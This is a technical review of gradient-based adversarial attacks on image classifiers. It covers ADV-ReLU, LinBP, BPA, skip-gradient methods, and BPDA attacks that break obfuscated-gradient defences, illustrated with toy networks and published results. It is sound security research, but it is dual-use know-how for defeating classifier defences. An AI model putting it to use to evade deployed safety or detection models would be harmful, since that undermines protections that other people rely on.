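With the signs written out, both scores equal |g| − c·|u|. A unit ranks high if its inherited gradient is large and its input is near zero, and c sets how much weight the input's distance from zero gets. With c = 1, the second unit of version B scores 3 − 0.15 = 2.85.

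This score is only a rough substitute for the error |g|·(d − |u|), mainly because it leaves out d. Two units with the same u and g get the same score even if the step will move one of them ten times as far as the other. The score leaves out d because the attack doesn't know the direction of its step until the backward pass has finished.

The score also depends on the scale of the loss, since it adds a derivative to an activation. Take two inactive units, one with u = −0.01 and g = 0.1 and the other with u = −0.15 and g = 3, with g computed from the margin. With c = 1 they score 0.09 and 2.85, so the second ranks higher. If the attack instead uses cross-entropy at a margin of −3, every g is multiplied by 0.047. The scores become −0.005 and −0.008, and the order reverses. FGSM normally ignores the scale of the gradient because it uses only the sign, but in ADV-ReLU the scale can affect which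 units change and therefore the signs of the gradient. On a very confident network, g is close to zero everywhere and the ranking depends almost entirely on u.

### When the altered derivative is better

The altered derivative isn't exact either. For a wrongly blocked unit, a derivative of 1 predicts a gain of g·d, which is too high by g·|u| because the unit's input must rise by |u| before the unit switches on. The ordinary derivative predicts a gain that is too low by g·(d − |u|). The altered derivative is therefore more accurate if d is more than twice |u|. The same condition applies to over-transmission.

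This condition suggests that ADV-ReLU should help most with attacks that take long steps. If a step is so short that no ReLU crosses zero, the margin changes linearly along it, and no step of that size can do better than the one given by the ordinary gradient. Changing the gradient can then help only by leading the attack to a region where later steps are more effective.

On version B the alteration works very well, provided that the sort rate is high enough to select the second unit, which is the only candidate. (A rate of 0.01 is meant for layers with thousands of units.) The second unit's contribution to the gradient is then 3·(1, 2) = (3, 6) instead of zero, and the total is

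(1, −1) + (3, 6) = (4, 5)

A single FGSM step now goes to (0.5, 0.5), where m = 1.05, the highest margin in the box. Plain I-FGSM ended at (0.5, −0.5), where m = −2. The predicted gain for the step is 4.5 and the actual gain is 4.05. The difference of 0.45 is the unit's weight of 3 multiplied by the 0.15 its input had to rise before it switched on.

The smallest successful ε for FGSM shows the effect on the length of the perturbation:

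| Network and gradient | Direction at (0, 0) | Smallest successful ε | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, ordinary | (1, −1) | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Version A, ADV-ReLU | (7, 2) | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Version B, ordinary | (1, −1) | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| Version B, ADV-ReLU | (4, 5) | 0.38 | 0.54 |

On version B, 0.54 is almost exactly the smallest possible length. I-FGSM also benefits. With α = 0.1, its first step goes to (0.1, 0.1), which switches the second unit on. After that, the ordinary gradient is (4, 5) anyway, and the attack succeeds at step 4.

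Networks on which ADV-ReLU makes FGSM worse are just as easy to build. Suppose the constant in version B's second unit is −1.6 instead of −0.15, and ADV-ReLU still selects the unit. The step to (0.5, 0.5) raises the unit's input only to −0.1, so the unit stays off. The first unit's output doesn't change either, because the effects of x₁ and x₂ cancel. The attack therefore uses its whole budget without changing the margin, whereas FGSM with the ordinary gradient would have raised it by 1.

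Correcting over-transmission has a similar risk. If we swap the input weights of version C's second unit, its input becomes 0.02 + 2x₁ + x₂. If ADV-ReLU then sets the unit's derivative to 0, FGSM moves to (0.5, −0.5), which raises the unit's input to 0.52 and lowers the margin by 0.5. The ordinary step would have raised the margin by 0.06. A unit just above zero can't fall far, but it can still rise, and a derivative of 0 leaves the effect of that rise on the margin out of the gradient.

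A low sort rate limits both kinds of damage. It also limits how much of the wrong blocking the method can correct.

### Raising a loss and lowering it

An attacker who wants to lower a loss J can ordinarily compute its gradient and step the opposite way, because the gradient of −J is minus the gradient of J. This relation doesn't hold for the gradients ADV-ReLU computes, because changing the sign of J also changes the sign of every inherited gradient, and therefore which units qualify for correction.

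On version B, the modified gradient of the margin m is (4, 5). For −m, the inherited gradients at the two units are −1 and −3. The second unit is inactive and its output would now have to fall, so it no longer qualifies. The first unit is active with a negative inherited gradient, so it is a candidate for over-transmission. The modified gradient of −m is (0, 0) if ADV-ReLU selects the first unit at the given sort rate and (−1, 1) if it does not, so in both cases it differs from (−4, −5), the negative of the modified gradient of m.

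The base attack therefore has to be written as maximising an objective. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the target label t, so it should compute the modified gradient of −L(x, t) and step along it. If it instead subtracted the modified gradient of L(x, t), ADV-ReLU would correct the units that matter for the opposite goal. The same applies to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises its objective, and to the path in Curls and Whey that first goes down the loss.

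### Perturbation sizes on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues tested ADV-ReLU on 1,000 ImageNet images with five networks and five base attacks, using a sort rate of 0.01. These are the mean ℓ2 norms for FGSM and I-FGSM on Inception v3:

| Base attack | Ordinary gradient | With ADV-ReLU | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 26.60 | 22.26 | 16.3% |
| I-FGSM | 1.0255 | 0.9862 | 3.8% |

ADV-ReLU weakened the Carlini-Wagner attack on two of the five networks, making its perturbations slightly larger. A plausible reason is that this attack ends with a delicate balance between perturbation size and logit difference, and a gradient that is slightly wrong on purpose shifts that balance away from the smallest perturbation.

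The FGSM row is easier to interpret as a step size. Liu and colleagues used Foolbox, a software library of attacks, whose version of FGSM gradually increases the step ε until the network misclassifies the image. Inception v3 has 268,203 input values, so, ignoring clipping, a mean length of 26.60 corresponds to a mean ε of 0.051 (about 13 levels out of 255), and 22.26 corresponds to 0.043 (about 11 levels).

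Those averages are high for a network whose accuracy FGSM halves at an ε of only 2 levels, so a few hard-to-fool images probably dominate the mean here too. If 20 of the 1,000 images went from a length of about 220 to almost nothing, the mean would fall by 4.3 even if the other 980 didn't change. A median would have shown whether the length fell for a typical image.

For I-FGSM, the reduction of 0.039 is small compared with a single step of 0.001, which has a length of about 0.52. The attack would gain roughly as much by finishing one step earlier on one image in thirteen. The actual steps may have been shorter. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* lists a binary search and an early stop as default settings for this attack, and the search can reduce the step size along with the budget.

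The larger gain for FGSM fits the condition derived above, since a long step moves more units by at least twice their distance from zero. However, a few extreme images could produce the same pattern by skewing the FGSM mean.

Changing the base attack shrank perturbations far more than changing the gradient did. Replacing FGSM with I-FGSM made the mean perturbation 26 times smaller, and FGSM with ADV-ReLU still needed perturbations about 22 times as long as plain I-FGSM did. Replacing I-FGSM reduced the mean by 21% with the Carlini-Wagner attack and by 41% with Curls and Whey, whereas adding ADV-ReLU to I-FGSM reduced it by 3.8%. These attacks differ in how much computation they need, but ADV-ReLU adds only a ranking of units to a backward pass that the attack runs anyway, so its small gain could still be worth having.

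### Transfer, and the missing control

The transfer results look stronger. I-FGSM examples made on another network fooled Inception v4 77.7% of the time with the ordinary gradient and 84.7% with ADV-ReLU. The standard error of the difference between two such rates, each measured on 1,000 images, is about 1.7 points, so the seven-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

But this test used a budget of ε = 0.3, which is Foolbox's default for the attack and almost five times the 16/255 that Dong and colleagues allowed. A change of 0.3 per pixel is plainly visible in a photograph. At 16/255, Dong and colleagues' I-FGSM examples fooled Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time, so a result at 0.3 may not carry over to the budgets that most transfer studies use. ADV-ReLU might also move more pixels to the edge of the budget, as momentum does, and the larger overall perturbation could explain part of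 the gain.

The experiments also don't show whether the ranking matters. ADV-ReLU selects units by a score, but Liu and colleagues did not include the natural control, which is to change the same number of units at random.

Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, later ran something close to it. They made examples on the image network ResNet-50 at ε = 8/255, replaced randomly chosen zeros in the ReLU derivatives with ones, and tested the examples on nine other networks. Averaging their results for the nine networks gives:

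| Share of zeros replaced at random | Mean transfer success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26.7% |
| 10% | 28.5% |
| 50% | 32.4% |

So unblocking ReLUs improves transfer even without any ranking, and some of ADV-ReLU's gain might not depend on its score. But replacing 10% of the zeros at random gained less than two points, while ADV-ReLU gained seven on Inception v4 with a sort rate of only 1%. This is some evidence that choosing the units helps, but the comparison is weak because the two experiments used different base attacks, networks and budgets.

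When Wang and colleagues instead set a random half of the gradient entries between two stages of ResNet-50 to zero, the mean success rate fell by about 1.5 points. Blocking 10% made almost no difference. Since ADV-ReLU's treatment of over-transmission also blocks gradients, any benefit from it would have to come from choosing the right units. It would be useful to know how much each of the two corrections contributes in a transfer attack.

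### What the white-box comparison leaves out

I-FGSM is the plain iterative baseline in the 2020 experiments. Liu and colleagues do not cite Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper, which had made PGD with a random start the usual test by then, though they do cite another paper Mądry co-authored.

This matters because random starts can also switch on a wrongly blocked unit, as they did on version B. Restarts need more forward and backward passes, so ADV-ReLU could outperform them at equal computation, but the published tables don't include that comparison.

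They also contain no comparison with PGD on a margin loss. Auto-PGD's tests had shown earlier in 2020 that changing the loss can make a large difference on defended networks. Combining ADV-ReLU with a margin loss would need some care, because changing the loss changes the scale of the inherited gradients and therefore ADV-ReLU's ranking.

The tables also have no error bars. This matters most for the 3.8% reduction, because Liu and colleagues tuned c, s and the step size, and tuning can account for part of such a small improvement. The two gradients attack the same images, so the most informative figure would be the average change per image, with its standard error. Without that figure, the direction of the I-FGSM result is plausible but its size is uncertain.

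A stronger test would put ADV-ReLU inside Auto-PGD, run it on adversarially trained networks, and give ordinary Auto-PGD the same number of passes. If robust accuracy were lower with ADV-ReLU, the correction would be exposing errors that a good attack misses. A smaller mean perturbation can't show this on networks that I-FGSM already fools almost every time.

### Searching over ReLU states

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes much more use of the on and off states of ReLUs. It treats each ReLU as a switch. Once every switch is set, the network is linear, and linear programming finds the best perturbation consistent with those settings.

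Version B shows how this works. The first unit can't go below zero anywhere in the box, so only the second unit's switch matters:

- With the second unit off, the margin is x₁ − x₂ − 3. The highest value consistent with that setting is −2, at (0.5, −0.5).
- With the second unit on, the margin is 4x₁ + 5x₂ − 3.45. The highest value is 1.05, at (0.5, 0.5).

Comparing the two gives the true maximum wherever the attack starts. ADV-ReLU also reaches this point, but it assumes that the second unit will end up on, without comparing the alternative.

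A network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ combinations of on/off settings, too many to try one by one. Zhang and colleagues' BaB-Attack therefore fixes a few ReLUs at a time and computes a bound on the margin for each partial setting. If the bound rules out an error, the search discards every combination that includes that partial setting. It concentrates on the partial settings whose bounds leave the most room for an error. BaB-Attack also starts local searches from inputs that almost cause an error, which it gets from attacks that need less computation, such as PGD. Each local search keeps most of the ReLUs as they were for that input and searches over the settings of the rest.

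BaB-Attack found adversarial examples where attacks that search the input space had failed. In the talk *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang says the test cases had already resisted AutoAttack and 1,000-step PGD with 500 restarts, and that no verifier could prove the network robust on them. BaB-Attack was about ten times faster than a general-purpose solver but still needed more computation than ordinary attacks.

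This supports Liu and colleagues' account of the problem more than their solution. Gradient attacks get stuck among the wrong ReLU states on some hard cases, and searching over those states can free them. But BaB-Attack evaluates combinations of states with the network's exact formulas, whereas ADV-ReLU changes individual derivatives according to a score, without such a check.

### Later work on ADV-ReLU

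The same group published a journal version, *Gradient Correction for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2023). It adds experiments on CIFAR-10 and with VMI-FGSM, the variance-tuning attack, and again reports smaller perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. VMI-FGSM is a good test because it already averages gradients over random nearby points, where some inactive ReLUs switch on. A further gain from adding ADV-ReLU suggests that averaging doesn't recover everything ADV-ReLU does.

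No independent replication of either version appears to exist, and ADV-ReLU has had little visible influence on closely related work. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, they were the first to show that blocked gradients harm transfer. They don't cite the 2020 ADV-ReLU paper, in which Hongying Liu and colleagues proposed that blocked gradients mislead attacks and reported better transfer after unblocking some of them. They do cite two other papers that Liu co-wrote with Wang.

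## What happens when the ReLU derivative is replaced altogether?

ADV-ReLU corrects about one candidate unit in a hundred and leaves the rest of the backward pass unchanged. Other methods use a substitute derivative for every unit in a layer. They also keep the forward pass exact, so the network's predictions and loss stay the same, but the attack follows a vector that is no longer the gradient of that loss.

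Liu and colleagues advised against replacing the ReLU derivative altogether. They argued that the derivative of a function such as Leaky ReLU, which never blocks a gradient completely, would put too many wrong values into the backward pass. Later results suggest that these wrong values often help, mainly in transfer attacks and white-box attacks with few steps.

### Guided backpropagation

Researchers first altered ReLU derivatives to make pictures. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see which parts of an image activate a chosen unit deep inside a network. Their method, guided backpropagation, gave sharper pictures than the ordinary gradient or an earlier method called the deconvnet. The three differ only in what they do at a ReLU with input u and inherited gradient g:

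| u | g | Ordinary gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Passes g | Passes g | Passes g |
| Positive | Negative | Passes g | Blocks g | Blocks g |
| Negative | Positive | Blocks g | Passes g | Blocks g |
| Negative | Negative | Blocks g | Blocks g | Blocks g |

Blocking the negative values of g leaves out units that would lower the chosen output. Springenberg and colleagues say that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

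ADV-ReLU lies between these methods. If its sort rate were 1 instead of 0.01, it would become guided backpropagation when correcting only over-transmission, and the deconvnet when making both corrections. On version C of the small network, guided backpropagation blocks the second unit and gives the direction (1, −1), which lets FGSM succeed. Guided backpropagation changes nothing on version B, because the second unit is inactive and stays blocked.

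### Defences that hide the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made substitute derivatives a standard attack tool in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They studied obfuscated gradients, their term for gradients that a defence's design makes useless to an attacker. This form of gradient masking comes from how the defence is built, whereas in FGSM training the network learns the masking.

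They distinguish three causes. Some defences include an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Some add randomness, so a single gradient is valid for only one random draw. Others run such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

For the first cause they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA):

1. Run the forward pass through the real network, including the awkward operation.
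2. Find a differentiable function that behaves roughly like that operation.
3. In the backward pass, use the derivative of that function instead.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest eighth before classifying the image. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD's gradient is zero and it doesn't change the image. But if a pixel rises by an eighth, the rounded value rises by an eighth too. Over that distance rounding behaves like the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attacker can therefore compute the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and use it to change the original one.

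Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, ICLR, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, using BPDA on four of the seven. These are three of the four:

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
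| Input transformations, ImageNet | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from patches | Over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Moves the image towards more probable ones | 46% | 9% |

Some of the input transformations are also random, so the attack on them averaged gradients over many draws. The fourth defence, Defense-GAN, replaces a handwritten digit with a similar one generated by a model, and BPDA succeeded against it only 45% of the time.

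Thermometer encoding was also combined with adversarial training, with a reported accuracy of 80%. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The network was vulnerable to BPDA because it had been trained against a weaker attack.

The paper also lists warning signs that an evaluator can check without designing a new attack. Something is wrong if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, if transferred examples beat white-box ones, or if random search finds errors that a gradient attack misses. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, and raising the limit substantially should make attacks succeed clearly more often. Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs from the start, since transferred examples had already reduced the accuracy of the 80% version to 67%.

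BPDA is still in use. The adapted attack that lowered the MeanSparse model's score on RobustBench is of this kind.

Two observations by Athalye and colleagues apply directly to ReLUs. The attack became far weaker or completely ineffective when they used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, so it matters that the forward pass is exact. They also mention in a footnote that an attacker can use BPDA on a network that is already differentiable to get a more useful gradient.

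### Treating ReLUs as the identity

Linear backpropagation (LinBP) replaces the ReLU derivative altogether. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) built on Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples transfer because networks are nearly linear. If so, examples made on a more linear network should transfer better.

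They first removed every ReLU from the last two blocks of VGG-19, an image network trained on CIFAR-10. This damaged its predictions, so they also tried retraining it. Then they kept the original network and ignored the same ReLUs only in the backward pass, which is LinBP. These are the success rates at ε = 0.03 against VGG-19 itself and against a different network, a wide ResNet:

| Gradient | FGSM, VGG-19 | FGSM, wide ResNet | I-FGSM, VGG-19 | I-FGSM, wide ResNet |
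|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.68% | 39.52% | 99.96% | 64.32% |
| ReLUs removed from both passes | 45.00% | 28.70% | 90.86% | 76.70% |
| The same, with the best amount of retraining | 82.28% | 55.38% | 99.66% | 91.36% |
| LinBP | 92.50% | 55.64% | 100.00% | 91.60% |

Removing the ReLUs from both passes made FGSM weaker on both networks, much as Athalye and colleagues had found with other operations. LinBP, which needs no retraining, matched or beat the retrained network. The FGSM result on VGG-19 is the most surprising, because the attacker has that network's exact gradient but does much better with an incorrect one.

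From a chosen layer onwards, LinBP multiplies by 1 at every unit instead of by ReLU′(u). Earlier layers keep the ordinary derivative. On version B, this includes the second unit's contribution, so the gradient of the margin is (4, 5) and FGSM succeeds, as it did with ADV-ReLU. On version C, both units are active, so LinBP changes nothing and FGSM still fails. LinBP therefore corrects wrong blocking but not over-transmission. It also passes the gradient through inactive units whose inherited gradient is negative, although their output can't fall any further.

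One practical advantage of LinBP over ADV-ReLU is that its derivative doesn't depend on the sign of the inherited gradient. Negating the loss L therefore exactly negates the LinBP gradient, so a targeted attack can step in the opposite direction.

Residual networks such as ResNet-50 need an extra correction. They consist of blocks that add something to their input instead of replacing it:

output = z + F(z)

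The copied z is the skip connection, and F is the residual branch, which contains the ReLUs. The derivative of the block is 1 + F′(z). In late layers most ReLUs are off, so opening them all makes the branch's part of the gradient much larger and drowns out the skip connection. Guo and colleagues therefore multiply the opened branch by

α = (size of the branch's ordinary derivative) / (size of its derivative with all ReLUs open)

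If the ordinary derivative has size 0.2 and the opened one 0.8, then α is 0.25. Multiplying the opened derivative by α keeps its new direction but scales it back to the ordinary derivative's size.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, LinBP raised the mean success rate of I-FGSM against five other networks from 51.53% to 78.38%, compared with 73.93% for the best earlier method tested. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the substitute, the mean rose from 22.18% to 46.24%, compared with 40.98% for the best earlier method. The results depend on the layer where the linear part begins, so an attacker has to choose that layer carefully.

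### A convergence theorem for white-box attacks

Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, tried to explain why LinBP also helps in white-box attacks. They proved a theorem about a network with one layer of ReLUs between two weight matrices:

output(x) = V·ReLU(W·x)

The proof assumes that an ideal adversarial example x* exists and that the attack minimises the squared distance between the output at x and the output at x*. All the weights are independent random draws from a standard normal distribution. Averaged over those draws, and leaving out a constant factor, the two gradients are

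ordinary: (x − x*) + (1/π)·(Θ·x* − sin Θ·(‖x*‖/‖x‖)·x)

LinBP: x − x*

where Θ is the angle between x and x*, in radians. A step against the LinBP gradient goes straight towards x*. The ordinary gradient has an extra term, which disappears when x and x* point the same way. If they have equal length and stand at right angles, the ordinary gradient is about 0.68x − 0.5x*, so its pull towards x* is only half as strong.

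According to the theorem, after any given number of steps, the LinBP attack is on average at least as close to x* in ℓ1 distance as the ordinary attack, provided the step size is small enough. This condition becomes harder to meet as the number of steps grows.

These assumptions are far from the conditions of a real attack. An attacker doesn't know x* in advance, trained weights aren't random, and the analysed update uses the raw gradient rather than its sign. The result is also an average over networks, so LinBP could still do worse on a particular one. But it does show that blocking by ReLUs can systematically distort the gradient, even in a network that wasn't designed to interfere with it.

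In a simulation that met the assumptions, the LinBP gradient was about 1.65 times as long as the ordinary one. LinBP still converged faster after Li and colleagues scaled both gradients to the same length, so the extra length wasn't the only reason.

They then ran I-FGSM on four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, with steps of 2/255:

| Network | 5 steps, ordinary | 5 steps, LinBP | 10 steps, ordinary | 10 steps, LinBP |
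|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.37% | 97.80% | 93.25% | 100.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.97% | 90.23% | 90.76% | 99.72% |
| DenseNet-161 | 58.25% | 82.56% | 87.53% | 99.81% |
| MobileNetV2 | 91.88% | 99.85% | 98.87% | 100.00% |

With a budget of ε = 0.1, LinBP's gains were large, but with 500 steps the attack fooled the networks every time with either gradient. On these networks, LinBP made the attack faster but found no errors that a longer ordinary attack would miss.

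The baseline may also be weaker than usual. Li and colleagues divided each gradient by its largest entry, apparently instead of taking the sign. Under that rule, only one pixel value is sure to move the full 2/255, and a gradient whose entries are closer in size produces a longer step. If LinBP produces more even gradients, it would lose part of its advantage under the sign rule. It would probably keep some, because it also improved ordinary FGSM, which moves every pixel by the same amount, on VGG-19.

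### A smoother substitute

Wang and colleagues thought that a derivative of 1 everywhere goes too far. Their Backward Propagation Attack (BPA), from 2023, addresses the same blocked gradients as ADV-ReLU. It replaces the ReLU derivative with that of SiLU, a smooth activation function equal to u·σ(u), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Its derivative is

σ(u)·(1 + u·(1 − σ(u)))

| Input u | ReLU derivative | LinBP | BPA |
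|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 1 | −0.03 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| −0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.03 |

A unit just below zero passes on nearly half the gradient it receives, while a unit far below zero passes on almost nothing. The derivative is slightly negative below about −1.28.

BPA also changes max-pooling, an operation that divides a layer's output into small windows and keeps the largest value in each. The ordinary derivative is 1 for that value and 0 for the others, so with separate windows of four values it blocks three quarters of the paths back. BPA shares the gradient out with a softmax:

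share of value z_i = exp(t·z_i) / Σ_j exp(t·z_j)

The shares always add up to 1. For a window holding 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and with t = 10, the largest value receives 73% of the gradient, the second 27% and the others almost none. It makes sense to give the second value a share because a small step could easily make it the largest.

Wang and colleagues report these transfer rates for PGD on ResNet-50 at ε = 8/255. The last column averages their figures for nine target networks.

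| Backward pass | Inception v3 | Mean of nine networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.34% | 17.6% |
| LinBP | 27.22% | 29.3% |
| BPA, ReLU only | 29.38% | 31.0% |
| BPA, max-pooling only | 20.26% | 21.7% |
| BPA, both | 35.36% | 37.1% |

BPA's lead over LinBP comes mostly from how it handles max-pooling, even though ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer. The smoother ReLU derivative alone beats LinBP on all nine networks, but it raises the mean by less than two points.

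The max-pooling experiment included a kind of control that the ADV-ReLU experiments lacked. When Wang and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the zeros in the max-pooling derivative with ones, mean transfer stayed at 17.6%. Using a softmax instead raised it to 21.7%, so it matters which paths the attack lets gradient through.

The choice of units seems to matter less for ReLUs. In the random test described earlier, opening all the closed ReLUs gave a mean transfer rate of 32.3%, and opening a random half of them gave almost exactly the same rate.

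The comparison with LinBP is less certain on other substitute models. Wang and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19, where Guo and colleagues had reported LinBP's large gain. The ordinary attack had nearly the same mean success rate in both papers (52.4% and 51.5%). But in the newer test LinBP raised it to only 54.1%, compared with 78.4% in the original, while BPA raised it to 59.1%.

The newer test used ten steps and the original used 100, but the number of steps can't easily explain the difference, since LinBP had gained 16 points on the wide ResNet with a single step. It seems more likely that the teams altered different layers. Until someone finds the reason, BPA's advantage over a well-tuned LinBP on VGG-19 remains uncertain.

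### When the substitute points the wrong way

LinBP can send an attack in a bad direction when a unit has no chance of switching on. Change the constant in version B's second unit from −0.15 to −5:

m = ReLU(1 + x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(−5 + x₁ + 2x₂) − 4

Within the budget of 0.5, the second unit's input never rises above −3.5, so the unit always outputs zero and doesn't affect the margin. LinBP still passes the gradient through it and again gets (4, 5). FGSM then moves to (0.5, 0.5), where x₁ and x₂ cancel in the first unit and the margin stays at −3. With the ordinary gradient, (1, −1), FGSM moves to (0.5, −0.5) and reaches a margin of −2, the highest possible within the budget.

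BPA avoids this mistake. At an input of −5 its derivative is −0.03, and its gradient is

0.93·(1, −1) + 3·(−0.03)·(1, 2) ≈ (0.85, −1.09)

The signs are right, so FGSM moves to (0.5, −0.5). With the original constant of −0.15, BPA's gradient is about (2.2, 1.6), which takes FGSM to the adversarial example at (0.5, 0.5). With BPA's gradient, FGSM therefore makes the best possible move on both networks.

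BPA doesn't always reach the best point in the box. With a constant of −1, the second unit can only just switch on, and the best point is (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is −1.5. LinBP reaches it, but BPA's derivative of 0.07 is too small to change the sign of the gradient for x₂, so its attack ends at a margin of −2.

BPA also depends on the scale of the numbers inside the network. If we multiply the input of version B's second unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function, and the ordinary gradient and LinBP are unchanged. But the unit's input is now −1.5 instead of −0.15, so BPA's derivative is slightly negative, and FGSM goes to (0.5, −0.5) and fails. Many image networks normalise the inputs to their ReLUs, which probably limits this problem in practice. Still, the SiLU curve has no natural width, and a different width might suit a different network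 better.

### Why can a false gradient beat the true one?

Replacing the ReLU derivative can work better than using the true gradient only if the attack moves far enough to switch some ReLUs on or off, or if it targets a different network from the one used to compute the gradient.

The white-box results fit the first reason. LinBP helped most when the attack took one or a few steps, and its advantage was gone after 500 steps. Guo and colleagues point out that very few units may be active in late layers. When few are active, the true gradient leaves out most of the network's possible responses to a long step.

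Noise gives another way to see this. Suppose we add random noise with standard deviation s to the input u of a ReLU and average the derivative over many draws. The average is the probability that the noisy input is positive:

average derivative = Φ(u/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With very little noise this is the ordinary derivative, 0 or 1. With moderate noise it rises smoothly through 0.5 at zero, much like BPA's curve. With enormous noise it approaches 0.5 for every unit. In a single layer of ReLUs that gives LinBP's direction, because halving every derivative doesn't affect the signs.

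A substitute derivative does in one backward pass roughly what vr-IGSM does by averaging over many noisy copies of the image. The comparison also suggests that LinBP should fail when it matters how far each unit is from zero, because LinBP corresponds to so much noise that this distance has no effect on the attack. The same thing went wrong with the constant of −5.

Replacing the derivative could also help transfer for another reason, though this one is harder to test. Two networks that learn the same task may have similar weights, in the sense Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, but differ in which ReLUs are off for a given image. A gradient that depends less on which ReLUs are off would then keep more of what the networks share. This would explain why LinBP and BPA improve transfer even in attacks that already fool the substitute almost every time.

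Wang and colleagues made a more direct but inconclusive measurement. They moved 1,000 images a small distance along BPA's gradient and along the ordinary gradient of ResNet-50, and recorded how much the loss rose per unit of step size. The figure was 240.5 for BPA and 149.2 for the ordinary gradient, which they take as evidence that BPA's gradient is more relevant to the loss.

However, they didn't scale the two gradients to the same length. For a very small step, a vector can raise the loss more than the true gradient does only if it is longer, and by these figures BPA's gradient would have to be at least 1.6 times as long. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign doesn't benefit from the extra length. A fairer test would take sign steps of several sizes and find the size at which the substitute starts to raise the loss more than the true gradient does.

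### Substitute derivatives in training

Adversarial training uses the backward pass both to make adversarial examples and to update the weights, and a substitute derivative can be used for either. Cihang Xie and colleagues did this in 2020 and called it smooth adversarial training. They kept ReLU in the forward pass and used a smooth function's derivative in the backward pass, which made the trained networks more robust. They then used smooth activation functions in both passes.

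Li and colleagues tried something similar with LinBP on MobileNetV2 and CIFAR-10. Using LinBP to compute the weight updates improved robustness, and also using it to generate the adversarial examples improved robustness a little more late in training. They measured robustness with ordinary gradients, so a stronger test such as AutoAttack might give different results.

In ordinary training, LinBP lowered the loss faster at first, but the final networks were about as good as those trained with the true gradient. LinBP was also less stable. At ten times the learning rate, LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, failed to converge with LinBP but still converged with the true gradient.

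### Skip connections and transformers

The skip gradient method (SGM) weakens whole residual branches, whereas the methods so far change single operations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Skip Connections Matter* that adversarial examples made on ResNet-18 fooled another network, VGG-19, more often when the backward pass ignored the last two residual branches. The success rate rose from 52.52% to 62.10%.

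SGM makes this adjustable. It replaces the derivative of each block, 1 + F′(z), with

1 + γ·F′(z), where γ is between 0 and 1

The reductions multiply along a path, so with γ = 0.5, the part of the gradient that passes through three branches shrinks to an eighth of its size, while the part that uses only skip connections is not reduced. The extra computation is negligible.

Wu and colleagues tested ten-step PGD with γ = 0.5 and ε = 16 out of 255 against Inception v3:

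| Substitute network | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.23% | 28.92% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.80% | 36.71% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.56% | 44.84% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.01% | 65.48% |

They conclude that networks with more skip connections produce more transferable examples. The SGM column supports this better than the PGD column, where ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are almost equal.

SGM and LinBP work better together than either does alone, even though SGM weakens the gradient through the residual branches and LinBP lets the full gradient through the ReLUs inside them. The two changes mostly don't conflict, because LinBP's factor α keeps the gradient in those branches from growing. On ImageNet at ε = 0.03, Guo and colleagues measured a mean transfer rate of 32.03% for SGM, 46.24% for LinBP and 52.04% for the two together. In the PGD test of Wang and colleagues, adding SGM also raised BPA's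 mean over nine networks from 37.1% to 44.5%.

SGM is the easiest of these methods to carry over to transformers, because it needs skip connections and not ReLUs. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, made this extension. A transformer block has two branches, an attention module A and a small ordinary network M, each with its own skip connection. Weakening both gives the derivative

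(1 + γ·M′)·(1 + γ·A′) = 1 + γ·M′ + γ·A′ + γ²·M′·A′

so a path through both modules shrinks twice. The paper reports better transfer in almost all its tests, which cover vision transformers and language models as well as convolutional networks. It also applies the same idea to networks without skip connections, by weakening the longer of several parallel paths.

LinBP and BPA are harder to extend. Each team tested its method only on convolutional networks, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that BPA may not apply directly to transformers, which lack the ReLU and max-pooling layers it modifies. They suggest adjusting the derivative of other components, such as the softmax that transformers use for attention.

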